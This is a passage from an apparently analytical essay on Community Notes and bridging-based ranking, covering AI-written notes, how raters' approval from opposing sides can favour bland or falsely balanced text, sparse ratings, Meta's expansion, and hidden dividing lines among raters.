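5. Once a note is public to raters, the Deletion Model checks its ratings every minute and may withdraw it after as few as three. This model counts ratings separately for raters with positive, neutral and negative viewpoint factors.

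The filters remove most posts. Over 28 days in June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts, and the Notable Post Model passed 116,649 of them. The language models drafted notes for 76,787 of these, and the software submitted notes for 8,981. Of those 8,981 posts, 946 received a helpful note.

During that period, the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those rated helpful, while its notes received 22 per cent of contributors' ratings. That last share is low partly because the software deletes many of its notes before they receive a verdict. For the same reason, the share of notes rated unhelpful understates how many failed.

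Miller and colleagues argue that AI writers add to what people produce. On 42 per cent of posts with a helpful note, no person had proposed one, and on 30 per cent, no AI writer had. They take the first figure as evidence that people saw the AI-written note and felt no need to replace it. But some people may never have seen the post, and others may write less now that AI writes so much. The daily number of helpful notes was 86 per cent higher in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer joined, but this comparison cannot show how much of the increase AI caused.

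### Revising notes with raters' suggestions

Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, give raters more direct influence on the text. When a contributor with a strong record flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the software decides whether to write a new version. Each version counts as a new note and needs its own ratings.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, or 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. The most common suggestions challenged a claim (40 per cent) or discussed whether the post needed a note (21 per cent). The software used 38 per cent of suggestions about sources, but about 1 per cent of those that expressed a value judgement.

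Notes had higher intercepts on average after revision. Suggestions from raters with extreme viewpoint factors were associated with smaller improvements, which fits the aim of appealing to both sides. But revision may not have caused all of the increase, because the software replaces notes more readily when they have poor ratings, and an unusually low score tends to rise on a second measurement even if the text is no better.

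Despite these gains, only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI-written notes and 9.0 per cent of human-written ones over the same period. De and colleagues suggest a shortage of ratings as an explanation. Even with all versions combined, half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters, and only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version also rated the second. Still, 76.5 per cent of the posts with a collaborative note had no other proposed note.

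### How AI-written notes have fared

AI writers went from a small share of published notes to about half in less than a year. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, November 2025) reported that one AI writer had published 1,143 notes since 1 September, more than any other contributor. By late March 2026, the *AI Community Notes tracker* from Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, showed that AI writers accounted for an average of 22.9 per cent of helpful notes over seven days. Indicator expected that share to reach 50 per cent by December, but it found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3 per cent of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May.

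These figures measure volume, so they do not show whether the average AI-written note is better. Three studies of success rates give different answers:

| Study | Period | AI-written notes rated helpful | Human-written notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all notes | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, one AI writer and people on the same posts | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
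| De and colleagues, all non-collaborative notes | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The first row comes from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think tank's study of 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers, which made up 7.4 per cent of all notes in the seven months studied. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters found 88.8 per cent of the AI-written ones helpful, compared with 68.5 per cent of the human-written ones. These percentages imply that about 20 per cent of AI-written notes reached a verdict, against 13 per cent of human-written notes. The AI writers' advantage therefore comes more from reaching a verdict more often than from getting more favourable verdicts. Part of the reason may be that AI writers get their posts from feeds based on user demand, and those posts probably attract more raters, while people can write a note on any post.

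In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months to compare its notes with human-written notes on the same posts. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on some of those posts. The AI-written notes were less likely to be rated helpful overall, but they also tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human-written notes. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the intercepts using only contributors who had rated every note on a post. The AI-written notes then had a slightly higher average intercept, 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in the share rated helpful was too small to be statistically reliable.

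In the individual ratings, the AI writer's advantage came mostly from neutral and left-leaning raters, who scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Among right-leaning raters the difference was about 0.01, and the fitted curve implies that those furthest to the right preferred the human-written notes. Li and Bakker conclude that AI-written notes received better ratings across the political spectrum, which is true of the group averages, but the gain was much smaller on the right.

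Raters credited AI-written notes with good sources and neutral language more often than they did human-written notes. But on posts with both kinds of note, 37 per cent of the critical ratings of AI-written notes said the note was unnecessary, compared with 26 per cent for human-written notes. The AI writer sometimes corrected jokes or opinions as though they were factual claims. X labels AI-written notes, so some ratings may reflect what people think of AI.

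### Accurate notes that did not pass

An accurate note can still go unpublished. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary included none for Spencer Pratt. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports that about fifty notes were submitted to correct this false claim, but none won enough agreement to appear.

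DiResta, who studies election rumours, later built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections and described the experience in October. Official websites often block automated visitors, so her program may have to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what election officials have already published. Its notes also attracted few raters. Its note on a viral false story about a politician received five ratings, and when she checked, only about 2 per cent of the more than one hundred notes on the main posts spreading the story had been rated helpful.

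These notes may have failed for different reasons. Miller and colleagues write that a note generally needs at least ten ratings to be published, so five were too few even if every rater approved. A note with enough ratings can still fail because one side rejects it. A developer who treats both outcomes as proof of a bad note would train a model to avoid subjects that attract few raters as well as subjects that divide them.

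### Training and filtering

The systems above use ratings in different ways, and most do not use them to train the model that writes the notes.

| System | Is the writing model trained on ratings? | How else ratings affect the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Supernotes | No | A trained predictor selects among 100 candidates |
| Li and Bakker's writer | No | ClaimOpinion filters the notes before submission |
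| Collaborative Notes | No such training reported | The software uses ratings and suggestions to revise notes |
| Community Writer, using Grok 4.20 | No such training reported | Trained models choose posts and filter or delete notes |
| Community Writer, using CN Grok | Yes | The same models choose posts and filter or delete notes |

CN Grok is the clearest deployed example of training on community feedback. Miller and colleagues say it was trained using information about what people had previously found helpful. They do not say whether its training used reinforcement learning or whether a predicted note intercept served as the reward, so the training may differ considerably from the method Li and colleagues proposed. Other developers are less free to try that method because X prohibits them from using its API or content to train foundation or frontier models.

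Filtering has already changed what AI writers submit. In the Community Writer's largest feed, the Notable Post Model removes about a quarter of the posts on which human-written notes succeed, but results in far fewer failures. Independent developer nathanpmyoung writes in *World's First AI Community Note* that he added stricter filters because his program had been showing too many mediocre notes. DiResta expanded her program from elections to health partly to raise its output. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well, but raters reacted badly to notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe. Her experience suggests that the quota rewards moving to easier subjects, although one program cannot show how common this is.

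There is much less evidence that training on ratings has changed the writing itself. Li and Bakker measured neutral language and better sources in notes from a writer that was not trained on ratings, so instructions, filters and the original models can produce those qualities without such training. Miller and colleagues evaluate the Community Writer as a whole and do not compare notes by CN Grok with notes by Grok 4.20. However, the software allows both models to submit a note on a random 10 per cent of posts. Comparing those pairs would show whether training on ratings makes notes more acceptable to both sides, and how else it changes the writing.

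## Whether rewarding agreement rewards blandness

Training a model on approval from opposing sides could make its writing blander, because people on different sides typically agree more easily on abstract statements than on concrete ones. Konya and colleagues raise this worry about their own method, since a score based only on agreement may favour statements too general to serve, for example, as the basis of a peace agreement. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on OpenAI's programme for public input on AI behaviour, gives another example. American Republicans and Democrats might both accept the principle that the wisdom of elders is important, but it is unclear how a language model should apply it to everyday tasks.

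### How a claim gains and loses approval

Suppose readers approve a text unless they reject one of its claims. Adding a claim then cannot raise the approval rate in any group. If 90 per cent of readers accept each of five unrelated claims, only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) accept all five. Under this assumption, the best-scoring text says almost nothing, whether the score is a bridging score or the overall approval rate.

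But readers may also approve a text because of what it says. Adding a claim then gains approval from readers who wanted to see it and loses approval from readers who reject it, and the effect on the score depends on the rule that combines the groups. In the invented example about charging drivers to enter a city centre, the vague answer has an approval rate of 0.60 in both groups. The compromise, a charge with exemptions, has 0.70 in group A and 0.55 in group B. The vague answer scores higher if the rule takes the minimum of the two rates (0.60 against 0.55), but the compromise scores higher if the rule multiplies them (0.385 against 0.36).

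The general condition under the product is simple. Let *g* be A's proportional gain and *l* be B's proportional loss, so that A's rate is multiplied by 1 + *g* and B's by 1 − *l*. The product rises if

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *l*) > 1, which is the same as *g* > *l* / (1 − *l*)

For the product to rise, A's proportional gain must therefore be larger than B's proportional loss. If B loses 5 per cent, A must gain more than 5.3 per cent, and if B loses 50 per cent, A's approval must more than double. In the example, B loses 8.3 per cent, so A would have to gain more than 9.1 per cent, and it gains 16.7 per cent. The product would still have risen as long as B's rate stayed above about 0.51.

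If A has 70 per cent of the people, weighting by population changes the condition to (1 + *g*)^0.7 × (1 − *l*)^0.3 > 1. The same gain in A would then make up for a fall in B's rate to about 0.42. If a claim instead raised B's rate to 0.70, A's rate would have to stay above about 0.56. Population weighting thus makes it easier for specific claims that the larger group likes to raise the score. Adding groups makes specific claims harder to reward. If a claim lowers approval by 5 per cent in each of four groups, approval in a fifth must rise by about 23 per cent to keep the equal-weight product from falling.

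When the score is the minimum approval rate across groups, a claim helps only if it raises approval in the least approving group without pushing another group below the old minimum. For example, a claim that changes the rates from 0.50 and 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.65 helps. But an optimiser that keeps raising the lower rate tends to bring the two together, and once they are equal, no claim that lowers approval in either group can raise the score. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the minimum.

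Compromises are also hard to reach one step at a time. Suppose that supporting the charge without any exemptions has approval rates of 0.75 and 0.40. The product is 0.30, lower than for the vague answer, so a system that accepts only edits that improve the score would reject this step and never add the exemptions. Blair and Larson designed their lookahead method to avoid a similar problem in choosing words. A system that compares complete answers can also avoid it if the compromise is among them. Konya and colleagues similarly point out that a balanced combination of ideas might win agreement even if none of the ideas would alone, and that ranking participants' individual statements cannot find such a combination.

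### The question put to raters

In the example, 40 per cent of each group don't approve of the vague answer, perhaps because they wanted an actual answer. How often real raters penalise empty text probably depends on what they have to judge.

People who are asked whether they agree with a statement have little reason to reject a platitude. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality. Employers and trade unions could both agree with it, but it would not help them decide what the wage should be.

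Helpfulness is a more demanding standard than agreement, because a reader can agree with every word of a note that adds nothing to the post and still not find it helpful. Community Notes raters can reject a note as unnecessary, and they often gave that reason when they criticised AI-written notes.

In the experiments by Bakker and colleagues, leaving out people's opinions lowered their agreement with a statement but hardly affected their quality ratings, so participants seem to distinguish agreement from quality. But quality is a broad term, and raters may give high marks for fluent or courteous writing. Asking them whether a statement would help someone make a decision would test for blandness more directly.

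Raters can also compare texts. Someone who agrees with both a platitude and a concrete proposal can still say which they would rather put forward. The dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders show how much information these comparisons add.

### The Israeli-Palestinian dialogues

Konya and colleagues ran these dialogues from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. They first held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, then a joint one with about 120 people from all three groups. A GPT-4 model condensed the highest-scoring contributions into short statements, which people from every side reviewed before the final vote.

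Participants voted on two lists, one of demands to world leaders and one of messages to residents of the region. They rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements within each list. The ranking score in the table gives a statement one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. The average score weights the three groups equally.

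| Statement | Lowest agreement in any group | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 |
| Recognise the trauma of both sides | 90% | 0.27 |
| Create an international fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 |
| Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 |
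| **To residents** | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 0.47 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 92% | 0.49 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 0.43 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 |

The five demands to world leaders received similar levels of agreement, but the rankings separate them. The ceasefire scored 0.88. Because a second place is worth only half a point, at least about three-quarters of participants must have ranked it first, with the groups weighted equally. Ordering the demands by max-min agreement would have put the ceasefire fourth and the inclusion of civil society in the discussions first. People from civil society organisations had an obvious reason to support that demand.

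The statements vary a good deal in how much they commit to. The demand for a ceasefire and the return of the hostages leaves the terms open, but anyone could check whether both had happened. The call to end occupation and settlement expansion takes a position on a central dispute. By contrast, few people would refuse to promote human dignity. The proposed fund has no stated size, donors or timetable, and the comprehensive solution it would prepare could be almost anything. None of the ten statements settles borders, the status of Jerusalem or the return of refugees.

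Agreement did not consistently fall as statements became more specific. Recognising both sides' trauma is among the vaguest of the five demands to world leaders, yet it had the lowest agreement of those five. However, the call to end the occupation had the lowest agreement of all ten statements. Ten statements cannot establish a pattern, especially since all of them came from contributions that had already scored well. Konya and colleagues also published only some of their results, and from the joint phase only statements meant for outside audiences, so any concrete proposals that failed are missing from the comparison.

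The choice of participants also limits the evidence. All were volunteer civil society peacebuilders, and Konya and colleagues warn against reading the results as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general. People who already work for peace may share specific beliefs that would divide the wider public. Their statements can therefore be more concrete than those the same method would produce with a representative sample, and statements that seem bold to outsiders may have been uncontroversial in the dialogue.

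One episode suggests that precision can make a statement easier to accept. The Israeli Jewish participants had named justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as a red line, something they would not accept from the other side. During the review of that dialogue, people worried that this would rule out any discussion of why the attack had happened. They eventually resolved the worry by agreeing that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, and that explaining it by analysing its causes did not cross the line.

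### Measurements of ambiguity

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tests whether ambiguous statements in fact win broader support. Its measure, DELTA, counts a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would mean in practice. Each rater considers a concrete case and answers two questions: whether the statement permits it and whether the statement prohibits it. The answers produce a judgement of 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited, or 0.5 if the rater says yes to both or no to both. If *x* is the raters' average judgement of a case, their disagreement about it is

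*d* = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

The ambiguity score is the average of *d* over all cases. If 27 of 30 raters think a statement permits a case and three think it prohibits the case, *d* is 0.36. It is 1 if the raters split evenly or if every rater answers 0.5, so many platitudes get high ambiguity scores. For instance, one of the test policies only affirms a university's commitment to truth, which does little to help anyone decide whether a lecturer's social media post breaks the rules.

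The researchers expected ambiguity to help statements win approval from both groups, because it can postpone a disagreement until someone has to apply the policy. They examined 413 statements from four Polis conversations, one from the Taiwanese consultation on Uber and three from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate. In the main analysis, ambiguity had no significant linear correlation with the lower of the two groups' approval rates in any conversation. No conversation showed a stable positive relationship when they raised or lowered the minimum number of responses per statement. In the Austrian conversation about energy, more ambiguous statements tended to score slightly worse.

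A further analysis used the Habermas Machine's statements for the UK citizens' assembly, limited to groups that began with people on both sides. When statements were more ambiguous, a markedly smaller share of participants strongly agreed with them. The shares who slightly agreed or were neutral grew by a similar amount in total, while the share who disagreed changed little. A score based on approval rates would only partly reflect this drop in strong agreement.

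These results weaken the claim that vagueness wins support, but they do not refute it. In both analyses, language models wrote the cases and played the raters. The researchers compared these simulated raters with people only once, on 20 university speech policies, and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.48. They also did not control for other differences between vague and specific statements, such as length. More importantly, Polis participants were expressing their views, not trying to maximise a score, so we can't infer from their comments what a model would write after thousands of rounds of training on one. DELTA also misses bland statements whose meaning is clear, such as one that merely endorses a ban on murder. In a stronger test, both sides would rate several versions of the same proposal that differ only in their level of detail.

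The Habermas Machine's statements were clearer and more informative than those of human mediators, which is also some evidence against the objection. But the mediators were seeking their group's endorsement too, so both sets of statements may have been blander than texts written for another purpose.

Some high-scoring texts are vague, and others take firm positions. In the Seattle conversation that Blair and colleagues analysed, the averaged minimum ranked a firm position on livable wages first, while pairwise disagreement ranked a vaguer comment about inequality above it. This result would be unexpected if the averaged minimum always favoured vagueness.

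Blair and Larson print statements from several methods meant to satisfy the least satisfied participant. On whether this is a golden age of democracy, beam search produced a flat no, although at least two of the five participants had said yes. Finite lookahead produced a long paragraph that called the state of democracy complex and multifaceted. On opinions from 41 people about improving life in Bowling Green and the surrounding county, the best-scoring statement named broad problems such as housing, transport and mental health. The worst-scoring statement had the most concrete list, including traffic cameras, arts education and tenants' rights. This ranking fits the objection that rewarding agreement rewards blandness, but the scores measure only perplexity, and no participant rated these statements.

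### Lost views and false balance

A statement can be specific and still leave out what some people wanted. Bakker and colleagues include a randomly chosen example about speed limits. One of the three participants wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another wanted lower limits in built-up areas, and the third was mostly content. The system wrote that the current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of driving fast. These proposals are specific, but the statement omits both requests for lower limits.

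*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that summaries written by language models systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the inputs. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures such losses by asking people whether they consider their own opinion a minority one, then comparing how well a summary represents those who do with how well it represents everyone else. Summaries can lose minority views even without being trained or selected for agreement, so a bridging objective is not the only possible cause. Such an objective may even help preserve those views if the minority is one of the groups whose approval counts.

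False balance is a different problem, in which a text omits or softens a true claim because one side disputes it. Suppose good studies show that a road charge would reduce traffic. An answer that reports this finding has approval rates of 0.85 in group A and 0.40 in group B. Another answer leaves the finding out but describes the proposed fees, exemptions and timetable in detail, and has rates of 0.70 and 0.65. The second answer is not bland, and it wins under both bridging rules, with a minimum of 0.65 against 0.40 and a product of 0.455 against 0.34. The average weighted by population favours the answer with the finding, by 0.715 to 0.685, but only because the larger group likes it, and it would do so with the same approval rates even if the finding were false.

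None of these formulas has a term for truth. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge a version of this when they distinguish a good summary, which rests on accurate information, from a consensus statement, which rests on the opinions of the people trying to agree. When publication depends on approval from both sides, accurate notes can go unpublished, as happened on X with notes about the Los Angeles mayoral election. Making texts more specific would not solve this, and asking the same raters about quality might not either, since people who reject a claim may also think less of a text that contains it. A developer who wants to prevent false balance needs a separate accuracy check that does not depend on both sides' approval.

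### Remedies

The most direct remedy for blandness is to require a text to meet a quality standard before its bridging score counts. Bakker and colleagues applied such a standard by training their writing model only on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. This training accounted for most of the system's gain in agreement, so a quality standard does not have to reduce approval. It is unknown whether the training also made the statements more specific.

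Konya and colleagues call for automated measures of concreteness that could be combined with bridging scores. The scoring method in *Agora* already has a language model score each statement from 0 to 100 on several qualities, including how concrete and testable it is. But models can judge this poorly. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* includes a set of 20 policies. Half sound vague but lead to agreement in practice, and the other half sound precise but lead to disputes. When the researchers asked a model to rate the policies' ambiguity directly, it ranked them in nearly the reverse of their DELTA order. The researchers built the set to expose this weakness, but a system trained on such ratings might still learn to write text that sounds precise but leads to disputes.

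Blair and colleagues suggest giving platitudes less weight, but the weights would apply to the splits that comments create among participants, so they would not directly lower a platitude's own score. If 98 of 100 people approve a comment, the averaged minimum counts that 98–2 split as much as a 50–50 split, so two people's votes can have a large effect. Pairwise disagreement already discounts such a split, because 4 × 0.98 × 0.02 is only about 0.08. To keep platitudes from ranking highly, a designer would also have to multiply each comment's score by a rating of its substance. Blair and colleagues leave the weighting to future work, so its effect is untested.

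There is more evidence for comparing an answer with other answers to the same question. Rankings showed that the ceasefire was the peacebuilders' priority when agreement rates could not. Using rankings alone, as the Habermas Machine does, can let a majority choose a one-sided text. One could instead require a minimum approval rate in each group, then choose among the remaining texts using a ranking that weights the groups equally. Konya and colleagues collected the votes needed for this and calculated the equal-weight rankings, but they did not compare how specific the chosen statements were with and without those rankings.

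Critiques let participants point out what a draft omits. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more weight, which is good evidence that critiques can restore lost views. The evidence that critiques prevent blandness is weaker, because a critic may ask the system to delete a claim as easily as to add one.

Critiques also come only from people who take part. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a small trial of a tool that uses language models to present the perspectives of people missing from a discussion. Student delegates liked the disagreements and overlooked viewpoints it raised, but some found its questions too general, so the tool's output was also somewhat bland. The paper also warns that language models predict the opinions of minority groups less accurately and may caricature them.

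Platitudes do less harm if nobody treats them as the end of the discussion. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* reports that representatives of vTaiwan, the Taiwanese process that used Polis for the Uber consultation, said they use such statements only as a starting point for in-person negotiations.

Publishing several statements removes the need for any one of them to please everybody. Some research takes this approach in generative social choice, which uses language models to write new statements and voting theory to decide which ones should represent a population. Blair and Larson describe work by Fish and colleagues (2024) that aims for a form of proportional representation, in which a group's size determines its share of the statements. In the example about charging drivers, the one-sided answer and the minority-favoured one could be published together, without removing contested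 claims from either to gain opponents' approval. At least 95 per cent of each group would then have an answer they approve, whereas the vague answer alone satisfies only 60 per cent.

Researchers have tried generative social choice on opinions about abortion and about improving life in Bowling Green. Blair and Larson object that it relies on the untested assumption that a model told to write the statement that maximises some objective does so.

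A platform could apply the same idea when it ranks existing comments, ordering them by bridging score but requiring the top ten to represent every sufficiently large group. In voting theory, a list of ten has "justified representation" if, whenever a tenth of the participants approve the same comment, at least one of them approves something on the list. A single platitude that everyone approves is enough to meet this requirement, and the other nine places can then go to anything. Graded ratings would help, because a group could then object that it rates a missing comment much higher than anything on the list.

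Even a well-chosen set does not replace a consensus statement. A city council deciding whether to charge drivers would learn from the set what each side wants, but would still have to find a plan both could accept.

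## Errors from missing ratings, wrong dividing lines and coordinated raters

Even a specific and balanced text can get the wrong bridging score, because the score is estimated from the ratings people submit. Too few people may rate the text, the scoring model may measure agreement across the wrong divide, and raters may not report what they think. Most of the evidence comes from Community Notes, since X publishes the program's ratings and other platforms have copied its method.

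### Notes that few people rate

Most proposed notes are never classified as helpful or not helpful. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes on X up to January 2025. Of these, 7.9 per cent had the status "helpful", 4.0 per cent "not helpful", and 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings. The 10 per cent that Chuai and colleagues report is higher partly because it includes notes that X displayed and later withdrew.

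Meta announced its own version of Community Notes for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in January 2025, when it ended professional fact-checking in the United States. It built the system on X's open-source algorithm. By September 2025, Meta had published about 6 per cent of proposed notes. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that around 900 notes were published in the first six months.

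Notes that do appear are often late. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites two studies of X that found average delays of 26 and 65.7 hours. In a study cited in *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), posts received about 50 per cent fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10 per cent fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours. Both average delays are well over 12 hours, though many individual notes may have appeared sooner.

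Many notes deserve to fail, so a low publication rate is not in itself an error. The Board gives two figures that are stronger evidence of error. In one study, 74 per cent of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it to users. In another, five prominent accounts that spread false information during the 2024 Southport riots in the UK published 1,060 posts at the height of the violence, and only one of those posts received a note.

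Comparing languages helps show whether notes go unpublished because too few people rated them or because raters rejected them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 7.76 per cent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85 per cent of all notes in their data. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, against 37 overall. When they reweighted the Greek notes to match the overall distribution of ratings per note, the Greek rate rose to 11.68 per cent, so the shortfall seems to come from a shortage of raters. The same adjustment raised the Korean rate from 14.19 to 22.83 per cent, while the Hindi rate stayed below the overall rate. The adjustment is imperfect because publication attracts ratings.

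More raters would help less where the sides disagree. X published 27.2 per cent of notes on scams and fraud, but only 7.4 per cent of notes on elections and 6.3 per cent on Israel and Gaza.

### Notes that appear and then disappear

Sparse ratings also produce wrong verdicts. In the simplified scoring model with two equal sides and a global intercept of 0.5, a note passes when the average approval rate reaches 90 per cent. A note that 85 per cent of each side would approve should therefore narrowly fail. With five raters from each side, however, it has a 54 per cent chance of getting the nine approvals it needs to pass. With 50 from each side, its chance of passing falls to about 10 per cent. A note that 95 per cent would approve should pass, but with ten raters it fails 9 per cent of the time.

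X recalculates scores as ratings arrive, which gives a weaker note several chances to pass by luck. Later ratings tend to lower its score. This could account for some of the 30.2 per cent of displayed notes that later lose their helpful status.

Chuai and colleagues emphasise a different cause, the change in ratings once a note is displayed. Notes received 39 per cent more ratings on average in the four hours after display than in the four hours before. The increase was 90 per cent for notes that later disappeared and 17 per cent for notes that stayed. The balance of positive over negative ratings also rose more for the notes that disappeared.

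A score can fall while support grows because much of that support comes from raters whose records resemble the author's, and the model attributes such support to viewpoint. These raters supplied 26.5 per cent of the ratings in this period. Raters with opposite records, who became more negative, supplied 7.9 per cent.

When Chuai and colleagues removed the opposing raters' ratings and ran the algorithm again, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose most. They conclude that polarised rating, more than poor quality, drives disappearance. But removing a note's critics will usually raise its score, and a score without them would no longer measure agreement between opponents. Better evidence for their view is that opposing raters also became more negative about notes that cited high-quality websites. The data cannot show whether those raters honestly disagreed or were voting in a partisan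 or coordinated way. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were about health or politics, or were on posts by influential accounts or left-leaning authors.

### The Oversight Board and Meta's expansion

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out if it extended notes beyond the United States. The Board relied mostly on research about X, because Meta shared only summary figures, in confidence. It advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and to initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks. It recommended waiting where Meta cannot support the local languages. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion as a whole, and made no recommendation on whether professional fact-checking should continue.

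Meta's reply to the Board, *Community Notes PAO* (updated 5 June 2026), lists the recommendation on these criteria as "implementing in part". Meta promised to report on its progress and consider the criteria, but named no country it would exclude. It later announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) responded on 10 September with a statement from its co-chairs. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the tests could lead to notes replacing fact-checking, and the Board wants Meta to keep both. This position goes further than the Board's March opinion.

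### A second line of disagreement

In the Birdwatch pilot, placing raters on a map instead of a single line barely improved predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the test on 55.7 million ratings from July 2026. They hid 2 per cent of the ratings and measured the typical error in predicting them.

| Viewpoint numbers per rater and note | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 |
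| One | 0.3085 |
| Two | 0.2899 |
| Three | 0.2892 |

The second number reduced the error by about a quarter as much as the first had, and the third reduced it by almost nothing. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a second number gave no improvement, so the gain does not come simply from a more flexible model.

A second dimension might still reflect only the subject of a note. To check, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used them to predict ratings of notes on those subjects. The second dimension reduced the prediction error more than the first did, so people who differ on it seem to differ consistently across subjects.

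Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first dimension as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second label is less certain because they had no direct measure of trust, and part of the dimension may reflect region or language. The dimension that predicted ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes also matched this second dimension only weakly.

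An invented example shows what a system misses when it divides raters along only one line. The raters are split equally between left and right, and half of each side trusts health agencies. One note corrects a vaccine claim by citing a health agency, and another makes a weak correction that most people find barely useful.

| Raters | Approval of the agency note | Approval of the weak note |
|---|---|---|
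| Left, trusting | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Left, distrustful | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Right, trusting | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Right, distrustful | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Sixty per cent of raters on the left and 60 per cent on the right approve each of the two notes. The agency note bridges the political divide but splits raters by trust. A model with only a political dividing line gives both notes a viewpoint factor of zero and, with a global intercept of 0.5, a note intercept of 0.10. These scores do not distinguish the notes, and neither note appears.

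If the model includes a second dividing line, with trusting raters at +1 and distrustful raters at −1, the agency note gets a second factor of 0.40 and the weak note gets zero. Both intercepts stay at 0.10, so a rule that uses only the intercept still rejects both notes.

X's data show a similar pattern. Among notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5 per cent of the fifth that divided raters least on the second dimension and 11.7 per cent of the fifth that divided them most. Notes in the most divisive fifth had low intercepts whether the model used one dimension or two, so adding a dimension would not get them published under the current rule. Some of them may simply be less helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open what a better rule should do. Requiring agreement on both dimensions would be stricter than the current rule, while accepting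 agreement on either would be more lenient.

### When a hidden divide lets a note through

The opposite error arises when people on one side of a hidden divide seldom rate. Suppose 90 per cent of raters on the left and 90 per cent on the right are trusting. Approval of the agency note is then 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.92 in both groups. Its intercept is 0.42, above the threshold of 0.40, although 80 per cent of distrustful raters reject it.

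The model's placement of zero determines whether a second dividing line would catch this. With the two groups at +1 and −1, the intercept is again 0.10 and the note fails. But the penalties on raters' factors push zero towards the average rater. If the groups are at +0.2 and −1.8, which puts the average rater at zero, the intercept is 0.42 and the note passes.

The agency note may well be accurate, and publishing it could be right. The same calculation is more troubling for a note that insults a minority. If the minority makes up 10 per cent of the raters on each side, and all of them reject the note while everyone else approves it, average approval is 0.90, which just reaches the threshold. Max-min agreement would give the note zero, but only if someone had listed the minority as a group.

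The Oversight Board shares Ovadya and Thorburn's concern about prejudices common to both sides. South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence that notes in India have this problem, in a country where political divisions involve religion, language, ethnicity and caste. The Board considers the risk plausible but says it is difficult to generalise from such limited evidence.

Adding dimensions could also cause problems. Selvam and colleagues warn that a model might then require agreement between people who differ in their taste in humour or writing style. A model with a single dimension carries a similar risk, because it learns whichever divide best explains the ratings. An expert who advised the Board gave the example of a country where contributors' ratings depend mainly on whether a post supports a particular football star. The model would learn that divide even if the country's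 serious conflicts were about something else.

### Rating to match the expected verdict

All these calculations treat ratings as honest opinions. In September 2022, the platform introduced a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match the eventual status of the notes they rated and falls when they don't. Contributors need a high enough score to write notes, so they have a reason to predict a note's status instead of giving their own opinion.

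Alimohammadi and colleagues represent the temptation with a simple formula:

reported rating = ρ × own judgement + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

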